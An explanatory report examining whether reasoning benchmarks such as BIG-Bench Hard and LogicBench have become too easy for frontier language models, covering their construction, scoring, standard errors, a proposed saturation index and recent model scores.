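# Whether Reasoning Benchmarks Such as BBH and LogicBench Are Too Easy for Frontier Language Models, and How to Measure Remaining Headroom

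## The benchmarks and how a score is produced

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure how well a large language model draws conclusions. Large language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and they write their answers one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A model's score is usually the percentage of questions it gets right. Headroom is the gap between that score and the highest score a perfect solver could get on the same test. It shrinks as models improve, and when little remains, a better model may score no higher than a worse one.

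This report focuses mainly on two benchmarks. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), released in 2022, has 23 varied tasks, including sorting words and detecting sarcasm. LogicBench, released in 2024, tests single steps of formal inference written in everyday language. Both were difficult for models at the time, but the best models had passed 90% on BBH by early 2025, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025).

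### BIG-Bench Hard

BBH is a selection of tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks by 450 authors from 132 institutions. The subjects range from biology and physics to social bias, and the contributors tried to write tasks that language models could not yet do. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best models of 2022 averaged less than 20 across all tasks, on a scale where human experts would score close to 100.

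Mirac Suzgun and colleagues selected the BBH tasks in 2022. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) lists their rules. They dropped every task that had more than three subtasks, had fewer than 103 examples, lacked scores from human raters, or used a scoring method other than multiple choice or exact match. Then they dropped every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater, which left 23 tasks. Randomly drawing up to 250 questions from each gave 6,511 in total (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*).

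Some of the tasks are small algorithms described in words, such as working out whether a Boolean expression is true, or whether a walker who follows a list of turns and steps ends up back at the start. Others depend on knowledge of language or people, such as identifying which of two nearly identical sentences is sarcastic, or which one-letter change to a film title makes it funny. In a typical item from the task on shuffled objects, Alice has a yellow ball, Bob a blue one and Claire a pink one. Claire and Alice swap, then Alice and Bob, then Claire and Bob, and the model must say which ball Bob has at the end. The answer is yellow, and finding it only requires tracking the swaps carefully.

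BBH is called "Hard" because the best models of 2022 scored below the average human rater on all 23 tasks when asked for the answer directly, a result the selection rule guaranteed. In the study that introduced the benchmark, Suzgun and colleagues also changed the prompt so that models wrote out their reasoning first. With that change alone, Google's PaLM overtook the average rater on 10 tasks and OpenAI's code-trained model Codex did so on 17. Dunham and Syahputra (2024) repeat these figures in *Reactor Mk.1 performances*, a paper promoting their own company's model. GPT-4 later matched or beat the human score on 17 of the 23 tasks. The average rater is a modest standard, though, and a model can exceed it while still far from a perfect score.

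### LogicBench

*LogicBench* (Parmar et al., 2024) is designed to test logic separately from the other skills that a BBH task requires. Each item requires a single inference that follows one of 25 patterns. Eight patterns come from propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if". Nine come from first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some", and eight from non-monotonic logic, which deals with rules that have exceptions.

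Modus tollens, one of the propositional patterns, infers "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q". In one LogicBench item, Liam will order pizza for dinner if he finishes work early, and he doesn't order pizza. The correct answer is "yes" when the question is whether it follows that he didn't finish early, and "no" when the question is whether it follows that he did. The yes/no version contains 1,520 such questions about 500 short stories, with 20 stories per pattern. Many stories come with one true conclusion and three false ones, so the correct answer is "no" for 1,000 questions and "yes" for 520. The multiple-choice version has one question with four options for each of the 500 stories.

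GPT-3.5 wrote much of this material. It supplied sentences for each pattern, templates joined them into premises, and GPT-3.5 then rewrote the premises as a small narrative. It also wrote the wrong options for the multiple-choice version, using a prompt that asked for irrelevant ones and suggested bringing in other people's names. In Liam's case, a solver can rule out one wrong option without any logic because it is about a Sarah who has already ordered Chinese takeout.

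Parmar and colleagues then read through the items and found that about 15% of the stories stated the conclusion outright, about 8% lacked a premise needed for the inference, and about 11% of the multiple-choice items had two options with nearly the same meaning. They fixed these by hand but may have missed other faults.

For the first scores they ran models in the versions of January 2024, with three different prompts, and averaged the results. Three graduate students answered a subset of 50 items for comparison. On the multiple-choice version Parmar and colleagues found:

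| Type of logic | Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional | 57.9% | 89.6% | 100% |
| First-order | 58.0% | 91.5% | 97.0% |
| Non-monotonic | 44.0% | 69.0% | 62.1% |

For the yes/no version, LogicBench reports separate figures for the two labels. In propositional logic, GPT-4 reached 64% on "yes" and 86% on "no", and the paper concludes that models recognise a contradiction more readily than a valid inference. That conclusion looks shaky, because the "yes" figure may be the share of the model's "yes" answers that were right. Guessing would then score about 25% on "yes" where one question in four deserves a "yes", and Llama-2 scores between 25.0% and 25.5% on five propositional patterns with that proportion. If the figures are calculated this way, "yes" scores lower simply because "yes" questions are rarer. On those patterns, a solver who gets 80% of both kinds of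 question right would show 57% on "yes" and 92% on "no".

### Non-monotonic reasoning

The bottom row of the table, where GPT-4 beat the students but no score was high, covers non-monotonic reasoning. Classical logic is monotonic, which means that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows after more are added. In everyday reasoning, new information can overturn a conclusion. For example, if most people are told that heavy blocks are normally on the table and that block B is heavy, they conclude that B is on the table, but they change their minds if they learn that somebody moved it.

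Logicians have proposed several systems for such reasoning, and LogicBench takes its patterns from a list of test problems that Vladimir Lifschitz compiled in 1989. In one of them, A, B and C are heavy blocks, heavy blocks are normally on the table, and at least one of A and B is not on the table. The expected conclusion is that C is on the table and that *exactly* one of A and B is not. Neither part follows by deduction, since C might also be an exception, and A and B might both be off the table. The conclusion depends on a convention of assuming no more exceptions than the premises require. By the same convention, if a LogicBench story says that birds normally migrate south for the winter and hummingbirds do not, the expected conclusion is that all other birds migrate. A reader who answers "no" because they thought of penguins is marked wrong.

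The opposite confusion, treating a strict rule as a rule of thumb, also occurs. In one modus tollens item, James's mother tells him that he will catch a cold if he forgets his sweater, and he doesn't catch a cold. He must have remembered the sweater, according to the answer key. GPT-4 answered that this doesn't follow, because he might have a strong immune system. Most people would also take a mother's warning as a rule of thumb.

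### From a prompt to a percentage

The same model can get quite different scores on the same questions depending on how the tester prompts it, and which prompts work depends on the kind of model. A base model has only learned to continue text and may follow a bare question with another question, so testers usually show it a few solved examples first (few-shot prompting). An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests, so it can take the question alone (zero-shot prompting). A reasoning model has had additional training to write out long step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

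With older kinds of model, the tester has to prompt for the reasoning. Suzgun and colleagues wrote three examples with the reasoning spelled out for each BBH task. Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote that reasoning to make it invalid, kept the correct final answers, and tested Codex with the new examples. Averaged over BBH, Codex did almost as well as with valid examples and better than with examples that had no reasoning. They also found errors in the original examples for at least three tasks, including one example that multiplies −61 by −3 and gets 123. They could afford to test only one model, but the result makes it hard to attribute the gain from such prompts to their logic.

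The model then generates its answer one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how often unlikely tokens come up. The choice between the two methods can change the score. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) describes an imaginary true/false test on which the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. Sampled answers are right 67% of the time, while greedy answers are right 75% of the time, because greedy decoding gets every question right where that probability exceeds 1/2.

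Miller advises testers to sample several answers per question rather than changing the temperature. If the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two samples per question reduce the variance of the score by a third, and four reduce it by half. No number of samples can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are on the test.

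A program must then find the answer in the model's output and compare it with the answer key. Simple rules are enough for BBH and LogicBench, although exact matching can mark a correct answer wrong if its format is unexpected. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that covered 4,576 openly available models before it closed to submissions in March 2025, avoided this problem by using multiple choice for its BBH tasks. It took the letter to which the model gave the highest probability as the answer, as Kearns describes. Every model therefore answers every question, but none can write out its reasoning first, so the scores are not comparable with those from chain-of-thought prompting.

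Testers often use a second language model, called the judge, to mark free-form answers. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn of circularity in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks*, since a judge may favour text that resembles its own.

A model's average score on BBH depends on how the tasks are weighted and which mean is used. BBH has 23 tasks but circulates as 27 files, because two of the tasks come in three sizes each. Averaging over files therefore counts the shuffled-objects task three times instead of once. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) pools all 27 files into a single set of 6,511 questions. For their harder successor to BBH, Kazemi and colleagues prefer the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply. Two tasks at 90% and 10% have an ordinary mean of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. The best general-purpose model they tested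 gets 9.8% by the harmonic mean, against an ordinary accuracy of 23.9%.

### Chance level and standard error

A model can score above zero on a multiple-choice test by guessing. The accuracy expected from guessing, called the chance level, is 50% on yes/no questions and 25% on questions with four options. Kazemi and colleagues count eight of BBH's 23 tasks with two options and another five with at most five. The 19 tasks that Kearns took from the Open LLM Leaderboard have an average chance level of about 30%, based on their numbers of options.

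When one answer is correct more often than the others, always giving that answer scores better than random guessing. Answering "no" to every yes/no question in LogicBench, for example, gets 1,000 out of 1,520, or 66%. Testers can adjust a score s for guessing by computing the chance-corrected accuracy (s − c)/(1 − c), where c is the chance level. On a yes/no test, where c is 50%, a score of 90% becomes 80%.

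A score also depends partly on chance in which questions were selected. Miller treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger hypothetical pool, and the standard error measures how far the score would typically vary from one draw to the next. For answers marked right or wrong, it is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. A model that gets 90% on a BBH task of 250 questions has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/250) = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 86.3% to 93.7%. Over all 6,511 questions, the same score would have a standard error of 0.4 points. To compare two models on the same questions, Miller recommends analyzing the difference between their scores on each question, which usually gives a smaller standard error because models tend to get the same questions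 wrong.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but LogicBench's yes/no questions come in groups about the same story. At 90% accuracy, 1,520 independent questions would give a standard error of 0.8 points. If a model always got either all or none of the questions about a story right, the effective sample size would be the 500 stories, and the standard error would be about 1.3 points. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which accounts for correlation between answers within a group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, this error was three times as large as the simple one.

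The formula fails on small samples. A model that gets 18 of the 20 multiple-choice items for one LogicBench pattern right would have an interval from 77% to 103%, and one that gets all 20 right would have a standard error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), named after the central limit theorem behind the formula, argues against using this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. That rules it out for scores on individual LogicBench patterns. Individual BBH tasks, with at most 250 questions each, are borderline.

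## What it means to call a benchmark too easy

Someone who calls a benchmark too easy may mean any of four things:

- Models beat the human baseline.
- The best scores are close to 100%.
- The best models score so close together that the test no longer shows which of them is better.
- The models have, between them, solved every sound problem, meaning every problem with a clear question and a correct answer in the key.

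These conditions often arise at around the same time, but each can hold without the others, and they call for different remedies. A test that can't separate the best models might only need more questions of the same kind. If models have already solved every sound problem in the test, it needs harder questions.

### Four claims that come apart

A model can beat people without coming near a perfect score. GPT-4 beat the graduate students on the non-monotonic part of LogicBench while scoring only 69%. On BBH, Codex passed the average human rater on most tasks in 2022, but the best scores kept rising for more than two years after that. BBH therefore still had valid problems left for models to solve, and it could still distinguish better models from worse ones after both had passed the human baseline.

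Two models that both score close to 100% can also still be distinguishable. If one gets 97% on BBH and the other 98%, the standard error of the difference over 6,511 questions is about 0.27 points, so the one-point gap is very unlikely to be luck. Models with such scores may also still have weaknesses. A model that gets 99% on BBH misses 65 questions, and if they all came from a single task of 250, it would be failing about a quarter of that task.

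Conversely, the best models can score about the same while still being far from perfect. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 small open models on sorting requests such as "Set an alarm for 7am" into categories. No model exceeded 80% on MASSIVE, a dataset of requests to voice assistants, and none of the ten pairwise comparisons among the top five showed a significant difference on the 500 requests tested.

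Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call this state stagnation. They use saturation only for tests on which the best models have similar scores near the top. In both states the test has lost discriminative power, the ability to show a difference between models that really differ, but stagnation can end. In their slides for the paper, Akhtar and Reuel give the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Models had similar scores on it until new kinds of model scored higher, so the test had still contained sound problems left to solve.

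Finally, a model can solve every sound problem on a test and still get a low score. The research group Epoch AI reports a 43% error rate for Tiers 1 to 3 of the first version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. If each error made the official answer wrong, a model that solved all the sound problems would score about 57%.

None of the four claims concerns how models get their answers. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* attributes saturated scores partly to training data that probably includes test questions. A test may therefore be easy for a model that has memorised it and hard for an equally able model that has not.

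### Easy for which models, and tested how

All four claims depend on which models the tester includes. Ganesh and colleagues call a dataset saturated when more than half of the tested models exceed 80%. SNIPS, which has only seven categories of request, qualifies because 32 of the 41 models exceed that score. One of the 32 is BLOOM-7B, which gets 91.4% on SNIPS but only 0.208 out of 1 on the study's overall score. Adding 23 models that score below 80% would lower the share to exactly half, and SNIPS would no longer be saturated, without any change to its questions. The verdict on MASSIVE also depends on the selection, because the largest model in the study has 9 billion parameters and much larger ones may do better.

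How a model is tested also affects whether a benchmark looks too easy. Ganesh and colleagues allowed at most 20 tokens per answer, which is enough for the name of a category but not for a chain of thought. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 did badly on every group of datasets, which they attributed to the limit. On BBH, Codex, whose results played no part in selecting the tasks, beat the average human rater on 5 of the 23 tasks when it had to answer directly and on 17 when the prompt included worked reasoning. Whether BBH was too easy relative to the human baseline therefore depended on the prompt.

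### A definition and an index

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and the best score is close to the highest the test allows. They don't use human baselines, which are often missing or inconsistently measured, and they note that models above the human level may still differ from each other.

They then turn the definition into an index between 0 and 1. Their figures for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, show how it works:

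1. Take the scores of the five best models. On MATH-500, OpenAI's o3 came first with 99.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 fifth with 98.2%.
2. Replace the number of questions, n, with a smaller "effective" number, n_eff = n^0.5. For 500 questions this is about 22.4.
3. Compute the standard error of the difference between the first score s₁ and the fifth score s₅, which is SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff). Here it is 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points.
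4. Divide the gap by the standard error to get R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE. Here R = 0.010/0.034 = 0.30.
5. Compute the index S = exp(−R²). Here S = 0.92.

S is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low when S is below 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9, and very high above that. MATH-500 is in the very high group.

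The index only measures whether the top scores are alike. The paper uses the best score any model has achieved as its estimate of the highest possible score, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition, even if it gets half the questions wrong. LiveBench, a mixed benchmark with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models only score around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as a sign of stagnation, but their count of highly saturated benchmarks doesn't separate such cases from tests that models have nearly solved.

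The formula even gives a slightly higher index to stagnant tests with middling scores, because s(1 − s), and therefore the standard error, is largest at 50%. With 500 questions, a one-point gap gives an index of 0.92 near 99% but more than 0.99 near 50%.

Some plateaus below 100% may be permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt can remove. Where the right output depends on something that isn't in the prompt, such as a reader's taste, no model can be perfectly reliable. Majumdar applied the index to several kinds of benchmark, and the results fit this idea. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, but most had top scores well below the maximum.

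LogicBench's non-monotonic questions could have a similar problem, because a model that hasn't been given the convention behind their answer key can reasonably give a different answer. In Majumdar's terms, this part of the gap is resolvable, since the tester could add the convention to the prompt. A plateau alone can't show that a test has such a ceiling, because scores on ARC-AGI-1 also plateaued before rising again.

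### What the index shows for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues studied how common saturation is in 60 benchmarks with usable leaderboards. They selected these from 190 benchmarks in 61 reports by major AI developers, plus others from highly cited papers and targeted searches. Saturation was high or very high in 29 of the 60, including 14 where it was very high.

Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, at 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those released in the previous two years. This trend wasn't statistically significant, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression with many other properties. Citation counts had no significant association with saturation after controlling for age. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers optimise for a fixed test over years of exposure to it, although they can't establish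 the cause from their data.

The other consistent predictor was size, with larger tests being less saturated. Part of this follows from the index's formula. If the first and fifth models score around 80% and are three points apart, the index is 0.97 for a test of 100 questions and 0.75 for a test of 10,000. A larger test does measure more precisely, so the result isn't meaningless, but the index would show some effect of size even if large and small tests had identical leaderboards.

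Surprisingly, Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 52 public benchmarks and 8 private ones, whose questions developers keep secret so that they can't leak into training data. (One passage in an earlier version of the paper counts 56 public and 4 private.) They conclude that secrecy doesn't prevent saturation, but eight benchmarks is a small sample for that conclusion. If about half of all benchmarks are saturated, the rates in the two groups would have to differ by some 37 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate protective effect.

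Tests with free-form answers, another supposed safeguard, were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which may explain the difference. Tests written by experts seemed less saturated than others of a similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI and BBH as examples.

### How much the labels depend on the settings

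The most questionable step in the index is replacing n with its square root. The usual formula for the standard error uses n itself. Akhtar and colleagues explain that their benchmarks range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand questions, and that with the full n the largest ones would have tiny standard errors and very low indices. That is a practical reason to shrink n, but not a reason to use the square root in particular.

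Using the full n multiplies R² by √n, which raises the original index to the power of √n. For MATH-500, the new index is 0.92 to the power of 22.4, or about 0.14, which moves the benchmark from "very high" to "low". The same calculation is possible for all five of the paper's case studies: MATH-500, LiveBench, LiveCodeBench (programming problems), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many fields).

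| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index with √n | Index with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 (high) | 0.0002 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.0001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 (low) | below 0.0001 (very low) |

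All five get a different label, though LiveBench is right on the border between "moderate" and "high". The order of the benchmarks stays the same. Akhtar and colleagues report a similar result for the whole set in their own sensitivity analysis, which compares their default settings (the top five models and √n) with three alternatives:

| Change from the default | Rank correlation with the default | Benchmarks that keep their label |
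|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Full n | 0.92 | 18.3% |
| No dependence on n | 0.88 | 23.3% |

With the full n, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks keep their label. Akhtar and colleagues stress that the ranking is stable and that most benchmarks move to a neighbouring group. But MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench each move three groups, when the largest possible move is four.

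The count of 29 saturated benchmarks is therefore much less reliable than the ranking. A test with at least a few dozen questions needs an index above 0.9 with √n to reach 0.7 with the full n, so at most the 14 benchmarks in the very high group could still count as highly saturated.

Using the full n doesn't give the right labels either. On MATH-500, a score of 99.2% means four wrong answers and 98.2% means nine. With the full n, R is 1.40, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 95% level. The top five models are therefore statistically indistinguishable on MATH-500 under both settings, and the label "low saturation" is misleading. An R of 1.96 corresponds to an index of about 0.02, so nearly the whole "low" group consists of benchmarks whose first and fifth models don't differ significantly.

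Luck contributes to this, because even five equally good models won't get identical scores. If their errors are independent, the best will on average score about 1.6 standard errors above the worst, which gives an index of about 0.07. With the full n, a test that can't separate its top models at all would typically get the label "low".

Humanity's Last Exam shows the opposite problem. Its first and fifth models are 11.4 points apart on 2,500 questions, but R is 1.23 when the standard error is calculated with √n instead of the usual n, so the paper's criterion treats them as statistically alike. Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless credit the benchmark with strong discriminative power. With n, the gap is 8.7 standard errors wide, which supports their assessment.

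There is some reason to use a larger standard error than the usual one, because leaderboards often combine scores from developers who used different prompts and settings, and the usual formula leaves out this source of noise. But adding more questions wouldn't remove that noise, so a smaller n is an odd way to represent it. The index also treats the errors of two models as independent, although the models answer the same questions. Miller's question-by-question comparison is a better way to test whether two particular models differ.

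### Is BBH saturated?

Akhtar and colleagues list BBH among the benchmarks that "remain unsaturated despite prolonged exposure". Kazemi and colleagues had already called it saturated in 2025, on the grounds that the best models scored above 90% and that BBH had become less effective at distinguishing between them. The two groups may have looked at different scores, or they may define saturation differently.

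The scores very probably differ. Akhtar and colleagues print the top five scores for MATH-500 and one other benchmark as examples of their data, but not for BBH. The accompanying code, EvalEval's *Benchmark Saturation*, takes BBH results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. If the label is based on those results, it applies to openly available models submitted before March 2025, which had to pick an answer without writing out their reasoning. Kazemi and colleagues were referring to the best models of any kind.

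Other public rankings of BBH are out of date too. On November 20, 2026, LLM Reference's *BBH* still ranked DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, first of 139 models, with a score of 87.5%. LLM Stats ranks 11 models, led by Qwen3 235B with 88.9%, Nova Pro with 86.9% and Qwen2.5 32B with 84.5%. The same site has a separate, longer list under the benchmark's full name, *BIG-Bench Hard*.

Old entries like these are enough to make BBH look unsaturated. With 6,511 questions and the default √n, the first and third scores on the shorter LLM Stats list give a moderate index of 0.51. The fifth score can't be higher than the third, so the full calculation would give 0.51 or less.

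The definition could produce the same disagreement even with up-to-date scores. Suppose the best model gets 95% on BBH and the fifth best gets 90%. The index is then 0.23, or low saturation, while anyone judging by the scores themselves would say the test has little headroom left. If the two scores were 93% and 91%, the index would be 0.80, and BBH would count as saturated under both approaches. Stale data or different definitions alone can therefore explain the conflict, and both probably contribute.

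BBH can still statistically separate models that score in the nineties. Near 95%, a difference of about 0.75 points is significant over all 6,511 questions, even without comparing the models question by question. But BBH leaves little room for improvement, because a model at 95% can gain at most five points, and fewer if some answers in the key are wrong.

Public rankings may also systematically hide saturation. Developers have little reason to report scores on a test they consider solved, so the rankings stop at the last models with published results. An index based on those rankings will keep showing a spread among older models. This weakens the evidence that expert-written tests take longer to saturate, since BBH is one of the two examples Akhtar and colleagues give.

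## How current models score on BBH, LogicBench and similar tests

Published BBH scores quickly approached the maximum, but few recent scores exist for the strongest models. Logic tests have newer results, which vary widely. In a 2026 comparison, three leading models answered nearly every question correctly on some logic tests, but none reached 90% on LogicBench.

### The record on BBH

The ranking site Codesota, which copied its top entry from LLM Stats, has BBH scores for models released after Codex. They appear here with the years of the models' release:

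| Model | Released | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 85.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 89.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 93.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash (base model) | 2026 | 88.2% |

The jump between the first two rows overstates one year's progress. Llama 2 was not the best model of 2023, and its prompt had five examples, while most of the 2024 scores used prompts with three examples and written-out reasoning. The improvement within 2024 is easier to interpret. Claude 3 Opus got 13.2% of the questions wrong and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the same developer, got 6.9% wrong, so the error rate nearly halved.

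No later model on the list scores higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the strongest later models aren't on it. Kazemi and colleagues observed in early 2025 that the latest evaluation reports no longer included BBH, which they attribute to scores above 90%. *OpenCompass* (OpenCompass Team, 2026) describes a public evaluation platform that can run BBH and more than 100 other datasets, but its own comparison of mainstream models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, uses six other tests, among them Humanity's Last Exam and LiveCodeBench. These sources therefore don't show what the best models of 2026 would score on BBH, and 93.1% is best treated as a lower bound.

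Kazemi and colleagues report near-perfect scores on many tasks, so the remaining errors are probably concentrated in a few others. If a model scored 99% on 15 of the 23 tasks and averaged 93.1% overall, it would average only 82% on the other eight.

### Weaknesses in BBH's design

Models improved quickly in these years, but Kazemi and colleagues also name weaknesses in BBH that allow high scores without equally strong reasoning. One is that random guesses are often right. Eight tasks have only two options, so a model that gets 7% of their questions wrong may have failed to solve 14% and guessed right on half of those.

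Some tasks also have shortcuts. The geometric-shapes task gives a list of drawing commands in SVG, a text format for images, and asks which shape they draw. An L command draws a straight line, and whenever a question has three of them, the answer is "triangle". A model can learn to count the Ls instead of working out the shape. In the Boolean expressions task, one line of Python can evaluate any expression. That is arguably legitimate, but it doesn't require the model to reason through the expression. Kazemi and colleagues give examples of shortcuts but no count, so it's unclear how much they raise scores.

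The questions are also short, at about 700 characters on average, and most need only a few steps of reasoning. Errors accumulate over longer problems. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, makes its errors independently and never corrects them will solve 97% of three-step problems but only 74% of thirty-step problems. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on a test of short problems and still often fail at longer ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote answers about seven times as long for the harder successor that Kazemi and colleagues built as for the original problems.

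Short problems make BBH easy, but a model that solves them has shown the skill being tested, at least on a small scale. When models can use a shortcut instead, the score is not a reliable measure of that skill, even if the score is low.

### Why developers still use BBH for base models

Papers about base models still commonly report BBH scores. Developers compare base models when choosing an architecture or a mix of training data. Because training a large model is expensive, they usually compare smaller or partly trained ones, which score far below 90% on BBH.

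*Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proposes a new design for models made of many small "expert" networks, of which only a few are active for any one token. It compares this design with a conventional one at 69 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). After training on 5 trillion tokens, the new design scored 52.75% on BBH and the conventional one 49.10%. This gap is more than four standard errors if the test used all 6,511 questions. The new design's score also rose during training, from 46.44% after about 1.4 trillion tokens. A competing design scored 46.69% at that stage, a difference far too small to favour either.

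The standard error accounts only for chance in which questions were selected. Training the same design again could also change its score somewhat, and one run of each design isn't enough to tell by how much. But the new design beat the conventional one on all thirteen benchmarks in the comparison, which makes luck a less likely explanation for its higher scores.

Some of BBH's weaknesses make it useful for testing partly trained and base models. Its problems are short and need few steps, so a partly trained model can solve at least some of them, whereas it might fail every problem on a test designed for reasoning models. Base models also don't have to write out their answers. According to the OpenCompass team, testers generally score these models by the probabilities they assign to the possible answers, and *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) does this with the Open LLM Leaderboard's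 version of BBH.

Small models have plenty of room on BBH even after further training. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) gives separate scores for each task for Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. It gets 80.4% on putting adjectives in the right order but only 4.0% on closing a sequence of brackets correctly. On logical deduction, its score depends heavily on the number of objects it has to put in order:

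| Objects to order | Score | Chance level | Chance-corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 67.2% | 33.3% | 51% |
| Five | 40.4% | 20.0% | 26% |
| Seven | 31.2% | 14.3% | 20% |

Further training doesn't always raise a score, even when there is room to improve. The same paper trained Qwen2.5-3B further with five methods, and all five resulting models scored between 30.0% and 31.2% on the seven-object task. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) started with a model built from 7-billion-parameter parts and added an expert trained on mathematics. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 7% to 40%, while the BBH score stayed at about 39%. BBH had ample headroom in both cases, but the training either didn't improve the skills it tests or improved them too little to change the score.

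### Large base models have stopped improving on it

BBH is also becoming less useful for the largest base models. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) compares three base models under the same test conditions. V3.2 is the oldest and has 671 billion parameters. V4-Flash is newer and smaller, while V4-Pro is also newer but much larger, with 1.6 trillion parameters.

| Test | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
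|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 45.0 | 46.5 | 53.9 |
| MATH | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| LongBench-V2 (questions on long texts) | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

V4-Pro has the highest score of the three on every test in the table except BBH. DeepSeek treats gaps of up to 0.3 points as ties, so V3.2 and V4-Pro are tied on BBH. V4-Flash is 0.7 points behind V3.2, which is only about 1.2 standard errors over 6,511 questions. BBH scores have also hardly changed since DeepSeek-V3, which LLM Reference lists at 87.5%.

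This is stagnation, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 93.1% shows that a model can gain at least five or six more points. The plateau may occur because the remaining questions need longer or more careful reasoning than a base model produces after seeing three examples. If so, later training would close the gap, and BBH scores at the base stage would be of little use for predicting which model will reason better after full training.

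BBH can still help a developer choose between two small or partly trained models that score around 50%. It no longer separates DeepSeek's largest base models, and developers have largely stopped reporting it for the best finished models.

### Seven logic tests compared

Unlike BBH, several logic tests have recent scores from strong finished models. The most useful comparison comes from *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a new logic test in Chinese. Researchers at Fudan University and Tencent ran three models from the summer of 2026 on seven existing tests to show that these had become too easy. Each model answered the same 200 questions per test at maximum reasoning effort, and missing or unreadable answers counted as wrong.

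| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthQuest | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 1 question |
| SATBench | 97.5% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 2 questions |
| ZebraLogic | 100.0% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 3 questions |
| FOLIO | 85.0% | 86.0% | 84.5% | 3 questions |
| DivLogicEval | 80.5% | 77.5% | 79.5% | 6 questions |
| LogicBench | 87.0% | 81.0% | 77.5% | 19 questions |
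| Multi-LogiEval | 81.0% | 79.5% | 69.0% | 24 questions |

TruthQuest, SATBench and ZebraLogic are saturated for these models. TruthQuest has puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth, SATBench turns logical formulas into word puzzles, and ZebraLogic has grid puzzles in which clues determine, for example, who lives in which house. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 200 puzzles on two of the three tests. Its true error rate may not be zero, since a model that fails on 1.5% of puzzles would solve all 200 about once in twenty tries. But the models score so close to 100% that only a much larger sample could reveal a difference between them.

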